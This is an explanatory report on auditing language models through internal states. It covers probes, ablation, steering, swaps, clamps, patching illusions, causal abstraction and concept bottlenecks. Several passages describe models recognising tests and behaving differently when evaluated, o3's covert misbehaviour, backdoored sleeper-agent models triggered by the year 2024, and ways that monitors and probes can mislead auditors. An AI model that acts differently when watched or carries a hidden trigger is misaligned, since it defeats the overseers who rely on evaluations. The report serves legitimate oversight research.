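# Auditing AI models through internal states that can be put into words and shown to cause outputs

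## What it means to audit a model from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. As it turns input into output, it computes a long series of internal states, each a list of numbers. Auditing a model from the inside means using those states, alongside the output, as evidence of why the model did what it did. To do this, auditors need to state in words what an internal state represents and show by experiment that it affects the output. Researchers have begun to do both on large models.

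A model may refuse a harmful request during a safety evaluation because it represents the request as dangerous, or because it represents the situation as a test in which refusal is the expected answer. The refusal can be identical in both cases, but the two explanations predict different behaviour after release, when requests come from real users and nothing about them suggests a test. Asking more questions is of limited help because each new question is also a test. An auditor can make the questions more realistic, but cannot tell from a refusal whether the model took them for real requests.

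Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful prompt if real consequences seem absent. The kind of test the model perceives matters too, so finding only that it recognised a test leaves out useful detail. In experiments on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found compliance 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model's reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries.

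*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) looks inside QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers searched for neurons (single numbers inside the network's layers) whose activity differed most between sentences where the model remarked on a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then held those neurons at their usual non-test level while the model answered. Refusals fell, even on questions where the model never mentioned a test either with or without the intervention. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, the refusal rate on those questions fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers fixed a matched set of random neurons.

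The researchers also split the overall fall in refusals by cause. The missing remarks about a test explained only 4–10% of it, which they could not distinguish from zero. About half (48–57%) came from losing a direct push towards refusal that the same neurons supply. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit on the effect of silent test recognition, since it also includes whatever else the intervention changed. The question "Danger or test?" therefore had no clean answer in this model, because the neurons that register a test also help to produce refusals directly. The result concerns one model, but auditors could not have found it by reading refusals alone, however many they collected.

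### Audits and auditability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with existing standards. Auditability consists of the features of an AI system, and of the processes around it, that make such an evaluation possible. Similarly, an accountant can audit a company only as far as the company has kept its records, however diligent the accountant is.

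According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The agreement does not ensure that the models can be audited, which depends partly on whether they contain anything an auditor can read and test.

Verma and colleagues also separate auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's decisions understandable to people. A developer could publish every number in a model without helping the auditor understand the refusal. They argue that a system can be auditable without being explainable, because documentation and logs also support a judgement. This seems right for checking whether a developer ran the tests it claims to have run, but it is less convincing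 for finding out why a model refused, because the record that matters there is the computation itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties verify the safety and security claims made by developers of the most capable models, with access to non-public information that includes model internals. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its information security and decision-making, so a reading of internal states could be only part of the evidence. An alignment audit, a term *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits to Marks and colleagues, is closer to the subject of this report because it investigates whether a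 model that seems well behaved is in fact pursuing hidden objectives.

Such an investigation requires more than chatting with the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should receive a model's internal states by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that it recognises tests. It also argues that if a developer can suppress test recognition internally, evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from such access, but the evidence on written reasoning gives its request considerable support.

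### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but it often omits the reason for a refusal. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time. The problem also arises without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models contradicted themselves, such as by answering yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. In Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which Apollo Research cites, internal signs that the model recognized a test without saying so appeared at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written remarks.

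Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrate this more directly in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They studied models trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often when a coding task resembled a test. They removed every detectable mention of a test from the models' written reasoning by resampling it. The difference in behaviour between test-like and ordinary tasks remained, at 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller replication.

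Written reasoning is still worth reading, because it can be part of what causes a model's output. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted reasoning steps one at a time and found that 74–88% of the steps in OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary to the answer on five of six tasks, while in most general-purpose models the share was below 18%. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed remarks about a test from the reasoning of another model, o3, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. But an auditor cannot take the lack of any mention of a motive in the reasoning as evidence that the motive was absent.

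### Layers, activations and concept directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token's position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, likens this stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns it into scores for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. It contains thousands of numbers in a large model and is opaque to human readers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders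 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

A toy model with three numbers is enough to show how one might read it. Suppose that at the end of a request the activation is (1, 0, 2). The next layer adds (2, 4, 0), which makes it (3, 4, 2). Suppose also that researchers have found two concept directions, meaning directions in the space of possible activations whose strength tracks how strongly a concept is present: (0.6, 0.8, 0) for danger and (0, 0, 1) for a test. To read the strength of a concept, multiply the activation by the direction entry by entry and add up the results. For danger this gives

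3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5,

and for a test it gives 2. The same sums on the earlier activation give 0.6 and 2, so the layer strengthened danger and left the test reading where it was. The final activation is exactly five times the danger direction plus twice the test direction, although neither the 3 nor the 4 means "danger" by itself.

One activation can therefore hold several concepts at once, because a sum of directions can be separated into its components. The separation is cleanest when the directions are at right angles, but a space of three numbers has only three such directions. If the toy model also has a direction for medicine, (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activation above gives medicine a reading of 3.4, even though only danger and test went into it. In a large model with 10,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 0.01, where 1 would mean that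 they coincide. Such a model can hold many more concepts than it has dimensions, with little interference, as long as only a few are active at a time.

Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it remains a hypothesis about how models store what they have learned. It fits a finding, reviewed by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. An auditor therefore cannot simply label each neuron. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in activations, find correlations, not causes. In the toy model, the auditor can tell from a danger reading of 5 that the concept is present, but not whether the refusal depended on it.

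### Three conditions

To explain an output fully, internal states must meet three conditions. Their content must be expressible in words, which makes them verbalisable representations. They must have a causal role, so that changing a state changes the output. They must also have coverage, meaning that the named states account for enough of the computation behind the output. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) similarly uses one stage of analysis to verify that a concept influences behaviour and another to translate it into human terms. A hypothetical model that answers questions for a pharmacy shows how any one of the conditions can fail while the other two hold.

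Suppose two directions in a model's activations determine every refusal it makes. Altering them reverses its decision each time, and nothing else in the network contributes. But one of them responds to a mixture of sentence length, certain brand names and the placing of commas, and nobody can say what these have in common. Researchers could label it "direction 2" and use the label to predict the model's behaviour perfectly, but they still couldn't say whether the model refuses for a good reason. Something like this could happen in a real model, since Schut extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and then had to find a way to teach them to experts.

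Now suppose the pharmacy model's internal states can be put into words but don't cause its outputs. Its activations contain readable entries for the drug, the dose, the danger and the decision, which together describe the whole computation. But these entries are only copies. The network works out its answer elsewhere, and no later layer uses them, so when a researcher replaces "lethal dose" with "safe dose", the model refuses exactly as before. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a state to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. An auditor who relied on the copies would be right in every case checked so far, but would have no warning if further training made them diverge from the computation that produces the answer.

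Gaps in coverage are less obvious. Suppose an auditor can read a model's internal state for "lethal dose", and removing that state cuts refusals of dangerous requests from 90 in 100 to 60. The auditor could truthfully report that the model refuses because it recognises lethal doses, but the remaining 60 refusals come from states that nobody has named. Those states might respond to spelling mistakes or foreign surnames.

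In real models, much of what causes an output may lie outside the states an auditor can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a technique called the Jacobian lens to read activations as single words, and a few such words could never reproduce more than 10% of an activation's variance. A small part of an activation may largely determine one answer and have no effect on another, so this figure doesn't measure how much of an output's cause the words capture. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" among the internal words of a model reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The named state accounted for much of the first two answers and apparently none of the continuation,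 so an auditor has to test how much a named state explains for each kind of output.

Researchers have tried two ways to obtain states that meet these conditions. Some build named concepts into a model during training, for instance by making its predictions pass through a layer of those concepts, called a concept bottleneck. Others use a separate tool to recover concepts from a finished model. The tool may return single words or, in the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whole sentences.

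## How researchers test whether an internal state causes an output

An auditor who reports that a model refused a request because it represented the request as dangerous is claiming both that a particular internal state helped cause the refusal and that "danger" is the right name for that state. Either claim can be true without the other. A state that triggers refusals might track medical vocabulary instead of danger, and a state that accurately tracks danger might have no effect on the output. Researchers have five main tests of whether a state causes an output, ranging from probes, which give the weakest evidence, to clamps, but a state can pass all five and still have the wrong name.

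### Probes and ablation

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations on requests that people have labelled dangerous or harmless, then fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. If the probe also sorts new requests correctly, the activations contain information about danger, or about something that goes with it, such as particular words. Later layers may ignore this information, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks.

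A flexible probe may also score well mainly because of its own ability to learn the labels. To check, researchers train it again on randomly assigned labels and compare the two accuracies. A probe that scored 95% on danger and 90% on random labels would be weak evidence that the model represents danger.

A detector can be very accurate without representing the concept it is named after. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that researchers had trained to turn harmful when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a direction from the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning it ranked a random triggered input above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the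 time. But they argued that activations for the two kinds of input lie so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The direction can flag triggered inputs, but its accuracy is little reason to think it represents danger.

Ablation goes further by removing the state and checking whether the output changes. In the toy model of the previous section, the activation was (3, 4, 2), the danger direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the danger reading was 5. To remove danger, subtract five times its direction:

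(3, 4, 2) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0, 0, 2).

The danger reading is now 0 and the test reading is still 2. If the model stops refusing, something the researchers removed was necessary for the refusal.

Necessity is usually a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues score it as one minus the share of the behaviour that remains after the state is removed. In the pharmacy example, removing the "lethal dose" state cut refusals from 90 in 100 to 60, so the necessity score is 1 − 60/90, or one third. To test sufficiency, researchers keep the state and replace everything else with reference values. If 45 refusals remained, the sufficiency score would be 45/90, or one half. Barez and colleagues note that a small set of components is rarely both necessary and sufficient, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

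Ablation can overstate a state's role because concepts overlap. In the toy model, the ablation also lowers the reading along the medicine direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), from 3.4 to 1.6. If the refusal disappears, this unintended drop may be the cause. Ablation can also understate a state's role. A model may hold the same information in several places, or components that normally do nothing may take over when another one fails, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the state played no role. Ablation hardly tests whether the direction's name is accurate, because the refusals would disappear whatever researchers called it.

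### Steering and swaps

In steering, researchers add a concept direction to an activation. Adding five times the danger direction to (0, 0, 2) produces (3, 4, 2) again. If the model now refuses a harmless request, the direction can produce refusals, at least in that setting. Steering also tests the name "danger", which predicts more refusals when researchers add the direction and fewer when they subtract it. This test is modest because the names "illegality" and "this is a test" predict the same changes.

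Steering can cause refusals through a state that played no part in the refusals the auditor wants to explain, just as a handbrake can stop a car even though the driver used the foot brake at the last traffic light. Strong steering may also push the activation far beyond anything the model normally computes.

A swap makes a more specific prediction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in", record an activation, and insert it into the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", the activation probably carries information about where the landmark is. To swap a single concept, they change the activation only along its direction:

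new activation = old activation + (reading from the other run − old reading) × direction.

Replacing the toy activation's danger reading of 5 with a reading of 1 from a milder request gives (3, 4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.6, 0.8, 2).

Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in a Claude model was a swap of this general kind. Swaps have an advantage over ablation and steering because many changes can spoil an answer, but far fewer can turn it into one particular other answer.

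### The addition network

The Stanford AI Lab explains the logic with a network that adds three numbers correctly. Suppose researchers guess that it adds the first two numbers, holds this partial sum in one hidden state, and then adds the third number. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, this procedure gives a partial sum of 4 and an answer of 9. On 4, 5 and 6, it gives a partial sum of 9 and an answer of 15. Now take the partial sum from the second calculation and insert it into the first, in place of the 4. The third number is still 5, so the answer should be

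9 + 5 = 14.

The researchers then do the same to the network. They run it on 4, 5 and 6, record the hidden state, and insert it while the network processes 1, 3 and 5. An output of 14 is evidence that the state holds the partial sum.

The result is informative because other hypotheses about the state predict different outputs. The output would stay at 9 if the state did nothing, become 15 if it held the finished total, and become 12 if it held only the first number, which the swap would change from 1 to 4. Ablating the state would show only that the answer is wrong without it.

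One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (called swap accuracy below) is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer that the procedure predicts. A network that adds perfectly can still have low swap accuracy if it uses a different procedure.

These swaps lead to the idea of causal abstraction. Write N for the network and H for the simpler procedure, and pair each variable V in H with a state L in N. H is a causal abstraction of N if changing V in the procedure and changing L in the network always have matching effects. For swaps, this means that for any base input b and source input s,

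N(b, with L set to its value on s) = H(b, with V set to its value on s).

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction as a common language for research on models' inner workings, partly to keep explanations from becoming "just-so" stories. Under its definition, an explanation must hold up in experiments on the model's internal steps as well as match the final output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's.

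A state can pass all these swap tests and still have the wrong name. Suppose the hidden state adds up only numbers below ten, while the network handles larger ones elsewhere. Every swap with small numbers will support the name "partial sum". Researchers then insert the state from a run on 12, 1 and 2 into the run on 1, 3 and 5. A true partial sum of 13 would give 18, but this network gives 6, because the state holds only the 1. The state is a cause of the answer, but the name "partial sum" is too broad, and it took an unusual input to show this.

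### Clamps

Researchers use a clamp to find which route an effect takes through the model, which none of these tests shows. They hold an internal state at its original value while changing the input. In the addition network, changing the first input from 1 to 4 normally raises the answer from 9 to 12. The researchers repeat this change with the partial-sum state clamped at its original value of 4. If the answer is now 9, the whole effect passes through that state. If it is 10, two of the three added points pass through the state and one takes another route.

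Feng and colleagues asked how much of the fall in refusals came from the missing remarks about a test, which statisticians call a question of mediation.

Clamping one state at a time can miss a causal route when the model has another route to the same output. Suppose steering switches on two states, and either one is enough to cause a refusal. If researchers clamp only one, the other still produces the refusal. Each test therefore suggests that the clamped state carries none of the effect, although together the two states carry all of it, so researchers need to clamp states jointly as well as singly. A clamp can also block more than researchers intend. If the "danger" state also carries information about medicine, clamping it blocks both kinds of information, and the result supports a route through the state without showing which information mattered.

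### Controls

Any large enough disturbance can change what a model does, so the effect of a named direction means little on its own. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with changes to random components of the same size. For a direction, the equivalent control is a random direction applied at equal strength. This is a fairly weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with anything the model uses, so any meaningful direction may have a larger effect. A direction for an irrelevant concept, such as cookery, is a harder and more useful comparison. Researchers should also measure effects on behaviour that the state is not supposed to influence. If removing "danger" reduces refusals but also ruins arithmetic, the state is probably something more general than danger.

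The most useful control for the name given to an internal state is a rival description of that state. If researchers think that a direction represents danger, a colleague might propose that it represents medical vocabulary instead. Both descriptions fit a question about lethal doses, so researchers need other prompts to distinguish them. If the direction represents danger, it should be active on a request to mix bleach and ammonia, which contains no medical terms, and inactive on a routine question about ibuprofen. If it represents medical vocabulary, the reverse should hold.

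Many studies name internal states without testing whether they cause the output. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool called Transluce to record which neurons stood out on 54 moral prompts, and a machine-written description of each neuron. About 5% of the neurons had descriptions related to ethics. On trolley problems, where a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life for five, the most active of these neurons typically ranked third in activity, compared with ninth on other moral prompts. Dasdan and colleagues don't conclude that ethics drives the model's verdicts on trolley problems, because they neither intervened on the neurons nor checked individual descriptions on these prompts. They point out that neither a high rank nor a small share of ethics-labelled activity shows how much ethics influences the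 output.

Researchers often find a direction using one set of examples, and it may work only on those, so they should also test it on new examples, on paraphrases, and ideally on a different kind of request. The addition network shows why a different kind of request matters, because testing a thousand more small numbers would not have revealed the fault in the name.

Researchers should also check whether the model could have produced the altered activation by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of interventions often create activations unlike the model's natural ones. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases it activates parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and the output then seems to confirm a false hypothesis. Taking the inserted value from a real run helps but doesn't guarantee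 a natural activation, because joining parts of activations from two runs may create a combination that neither run would produce.

### Patching illusions

Makelov and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. It has three hidden units and returns its input x. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. So the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

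Now try to swap an input of 5 into a run on 1, using a direction that points equally along the first two units and leaves the third alone. The starting activation is (1, 0, 1), and the swap changes it to (3, 2, 1). The output is

0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The swap used a difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one. This produced the result the researchers would expect if they had found where the network stores its input. Checking whether the activations after the swap are realistic would catch the problem, since the second unit is zero in every activation the network produces by itself.

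Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to predict who receives something, such as "Mary" when Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. Earlier work had found that one middle layer's neurons contributed little to this prediction, but an automated search found a direction among them that seemed to hold the order of the two names. Swapping activations along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that had no path to the output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and swapping the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Swapping along a direction they found in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

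Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a correct explanation. When they apply it to the third unit of the small network, which actually carries the input, the output of the swap drops from 5 to 1.8. This happens because the removal shortens the direction, and a shorter direction gives a weaker swap. Restoring its length brings the output back to 5. But the same is true of the illusory direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. With or without the correction, the check doesn't distinguish the unit that carries the input from the illusory direction here, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not decisive.

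They also argue that the GPT-2 result is too weak to mislead anyone. Swaps along the disputed direction changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues favor measuring the shift in preference, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task and each may shift the answer only partway. Both points are reasonable, and researchers would do well to report both measures.

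The deeper disagreement is about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues argue that the small network copies its input in more than one way, as if computing x − x + x, and that a swap exposing this reveals real structure. That seems fair as an account of what the network can do. But an auditor usually wants to know what produced an answer on an ordinary run, when the second unit was always at zero.

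### When too many explanations fit

The tests described so far treat a state as one unit or one direction. To test for a concept that a model might store in a more complicated pattern, researchers can pass the activation through a reversible function, swap part of the result, and convert it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, researchers can match any algorithm to any network that performs the task. Causal abstraction then can't show which algorithm the network uses.

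The proof needs five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must leave different activations at every layer, and every output must be reachable from some activation at every layer. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that different inputs leave different activations. If each activation identifies its input completely, a sufficiently elaborate function can compute from it any value the algorithm requires and make the right output follow. The explanation then attributes to the network a computation that the function performs.

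Sutter and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem too. They tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the same kind of name-prediction task. Using a flexible function, they reached 100% swap accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They measured this accuracy on held-out examples, so ordinary testing on new data would not have revealed the problem.

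*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects Sutter and colleagues' proof to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of implementation, the claim that a physical system implements a computation is trivial. Many philosophers expected causal requirements to solve this problem, but the proof suggests that they are not enough when the mapping between states and variables is unrestricted.

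The simplest response is to allow only linear mappings, such as single directions. The proof doesn't apply to these, and in the name-prediction experiments a linear mapping came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. But researchers will then miss any concept that the model stores in a non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they have no principled way to choose between restricting the mapping and leaving it unrestricted. They note that their theorem proves a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Researchers can easily check a result by running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If it succeeds there too, the success comes from the mapping rather than from anything the model learned.

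Simple mappings don't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively. Two candidate algorithms each achieved perfect swap accuracy in several places in the network. They also found many smaller parts of the network that computed XOR by themselves, and more than one consistent interpretation for a given part.

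It's unclear how much an auditor should worry when several explanations fit the same model. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to support prediction and control, so several can be acceptable at once. This works well enough when the explanations agree on every case of interest, but not when an auditor needs to know whether a model refused a request because it was dangerous or because the model recognised a test. Those two explanations predict different behaviour after release. The auditor then has to find an input on which they disagree, and should report both until then. It's also unclear how often large models have this problem. They have far more places where an explanation could falsely match, but they can also be tested on far more varied inputs, which could rule out a false match.

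### A readable state that did not correct errors

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could use readable internal states to fix a model's mistakes. They gave language models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open-weight model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

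Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of getting the models to detect hazards they had missed. They applied one to Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck of 33,732 named concepts, and reported its corrections and losses for the physician-written half of the cases. The other three changed Qwen's activations. One of these used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only some of which are active at a time. The other two added a direction calculated from the average difference between detected and missed hazards.

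| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Same intervention with random concepts, features or directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off 20 hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 corrected, 29 of 47 lost |
| Setting 20 hazard-related features to their usual level in detected cases (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79 corrected, 0 of 65 lost |
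| Adding a direction at layer 22, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Adding a direction at layer 23, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79 corrected, 7 of 65 lost |
| Adding a direction at layer 23, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None at this strength |

The random controls are the most valuable part of the study by Basu and colleagues. Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected more errors than the 17 corrected by targeted changes, which might otherwise have looked like a modest success. The best result from the fixed concept settings came from switching hazard-related concepts off, which is odd if those concepts carry the warning. They also found that 99.92% of concept values were below 0.01, and concluded that the named concepts contributed very little to what the model computed.

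The row of zeros is harder to interpret. Of the autoencoder's features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards, yet altering the top 20 had no effect on any output. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But altering the random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to show whether the features affect outputs.

Strong steering at layer 23 gained 15 more cases than it lost. At strength 5, the calculated direction gained ten more cases than it lost, while a random direction lost six more than it gained. This is reasonable evidence that the calculated direction has some causal role, though Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. Even so, 76% of the missed hazards remained undetected.

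The gap between what Qwen represented and what it did is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They calculated that figure by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different kind of quantity. Their software also searched for set phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". When they corrected for this, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

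The probe's name may also be misleading, because part of its success may come from telling invented cases from real ones. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The physician's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier that recognised only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe did much better than that, so this difference can't explain all of its success.

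Basu and colleagues propose using such a probe as a separate monitor to flag likely errors for a person to review. A monitor can work even if the state it reads doesn't cause the output, so the failed corrections don't count against this proposal. The monitor must still detect what it is meant to detect, and the real messages included only 12 hazards, too few to establish whether it would.

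## Building named concepts into a model during training

Developers can train a model to have a state that represents danger, instead of searching a finished model for one. They choose the concepts in advance, reserve a score inside the network for each, and train the network to make those scores match labels. An auditor then knows where to find each concept's score and what it is supposed to mean. Steerling-8B, the language model whose failures to spot medical hazards Basu and colleagues tried to correct, is built this way. Its design extends a simpler one for classifiers.

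### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a prediction into two steps. One part of the model, g, turns the input x into concept scores c. A second part, f, turns those scores into the prediction y:

c = g(x), then y = f(c).

The scores form a bottleneck because f never sees x.

Suppose the pharmacy model works this way and has only two concepts, "lethal dose" and "valid prescription", each scored from 0 to 1. It refuses a request whenever the following sum is above zero:

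refusal score = 6 × lethal dose − 3 × valid prescription − 2.

For one request the concept scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so the refusal score is 5.4 − 0.6 − 2 = 2.8 and the model refuses. An auditor reads the request and sees that the dose is ordinary. When the auditor changes the "lethal dose" score from 0.9 to 0, the refusal score becomes 0 − 0.6 − 2 = −2.6, and the model answers. The auditor now knows that the refusal came from a misjudged dose, and doesn't need to check any other route to the output because f receives only the two scores.

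To test such corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept scores with the true values and recomputed the prediction. The corrections did not always help, and this depended partly on how they had trained the model. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two of the options. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and meets g's estimated scores only when the model is in use. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

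prediction error + λ × concept error.

Koh and colleagues found that corrections can fail in jointly trained models when λ, the weight training puts on getting the concepts right, is too small. Corrections also helped less with a linear f than with a non-linear one, even though the models had been about equally accurate on concepts and predictions beforehand. An auditor therefore can't infer from good accuracy that changing a concept will have the expected effect.

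It also matters which concepts people check. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for these models, limits how many concepts a person may correct on each input. A person can easily review two concepts by hand, but Steerling-8B has tens of thousands.

### Leakage

A concept's score may carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the pharmacy model's training examples contain refusals for borderline doses in test prompts, and answers for the same doses in ordinary prompts. The model has no concept for "test". It can still score a borderline dose as 0.73 in a test and 0.71 elsewhere, and then compute

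refusal score = 100 × lethal dose − 72.

The first score gives 1, so the model refuses, and the second gives −1, so it answers. An auditor would read both scores as "probably a lethal dose" and miss the difference of 0.02 that decided the outcome.

The usual correction wouldn't expose this, because its results match the concept's name. Setting "lethal dose" to 1 gives 28, so the model refuses, and setting it to 0 gives −72, so it answers. To find the problem, the auditor would have to compare the concept's values for the same dose in a test prompt and an ordinary one, and then replace the 0.73 with the 0.71.

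Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that learned concept scores encoded information beyond the chosen concepts, and that natural remedies did not fully solve the problem. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) pointed to two causes: a list of concepts that omits something the prediction needs, and a concept predictor too simple for the task. The example has the first cause, because its list omits "test". If "test" were on the list, the model could give it its own score, and encoding it in the "lethal dose" score would improve the model's predictions less.

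Rounding every score to 0 or 1 also removes the difference between 0.73 and 0.71, but it discards real uncertainty about the dose. Rounding protects less in a model with thousands of concepts, because a pattern of ones and zeros across concepts that nobody checks can carry a lot of information. In independent training, f learns only from true labels, so training does not reward g for putting a hidden code in its scores.

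*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' technical report on its model Steerling-8B, explains why independent training is awkward for a language model. A model that has only worked from true labels would be unprepared for use, when there are no labels and it must rely on its own scores. As a compromise, Guide Labs used the labels heavily at first and then phased them out.

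### How Steerling-8B computes a word

To label its training text, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the roughly 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts, and had a language model name each group. It then trained a smaller model to apply these labels to about 11 billion passages of training text. The labels range from broad subjects to tone.

To check the names, the company showed people only the words that were unusually common in a concept's passages. Across 100 concepts, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of ratings and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, names written by people scored 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. These results are decent evidence that most names describe the labelled passages,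 but they don't test the scores that Steerling-8B computes.

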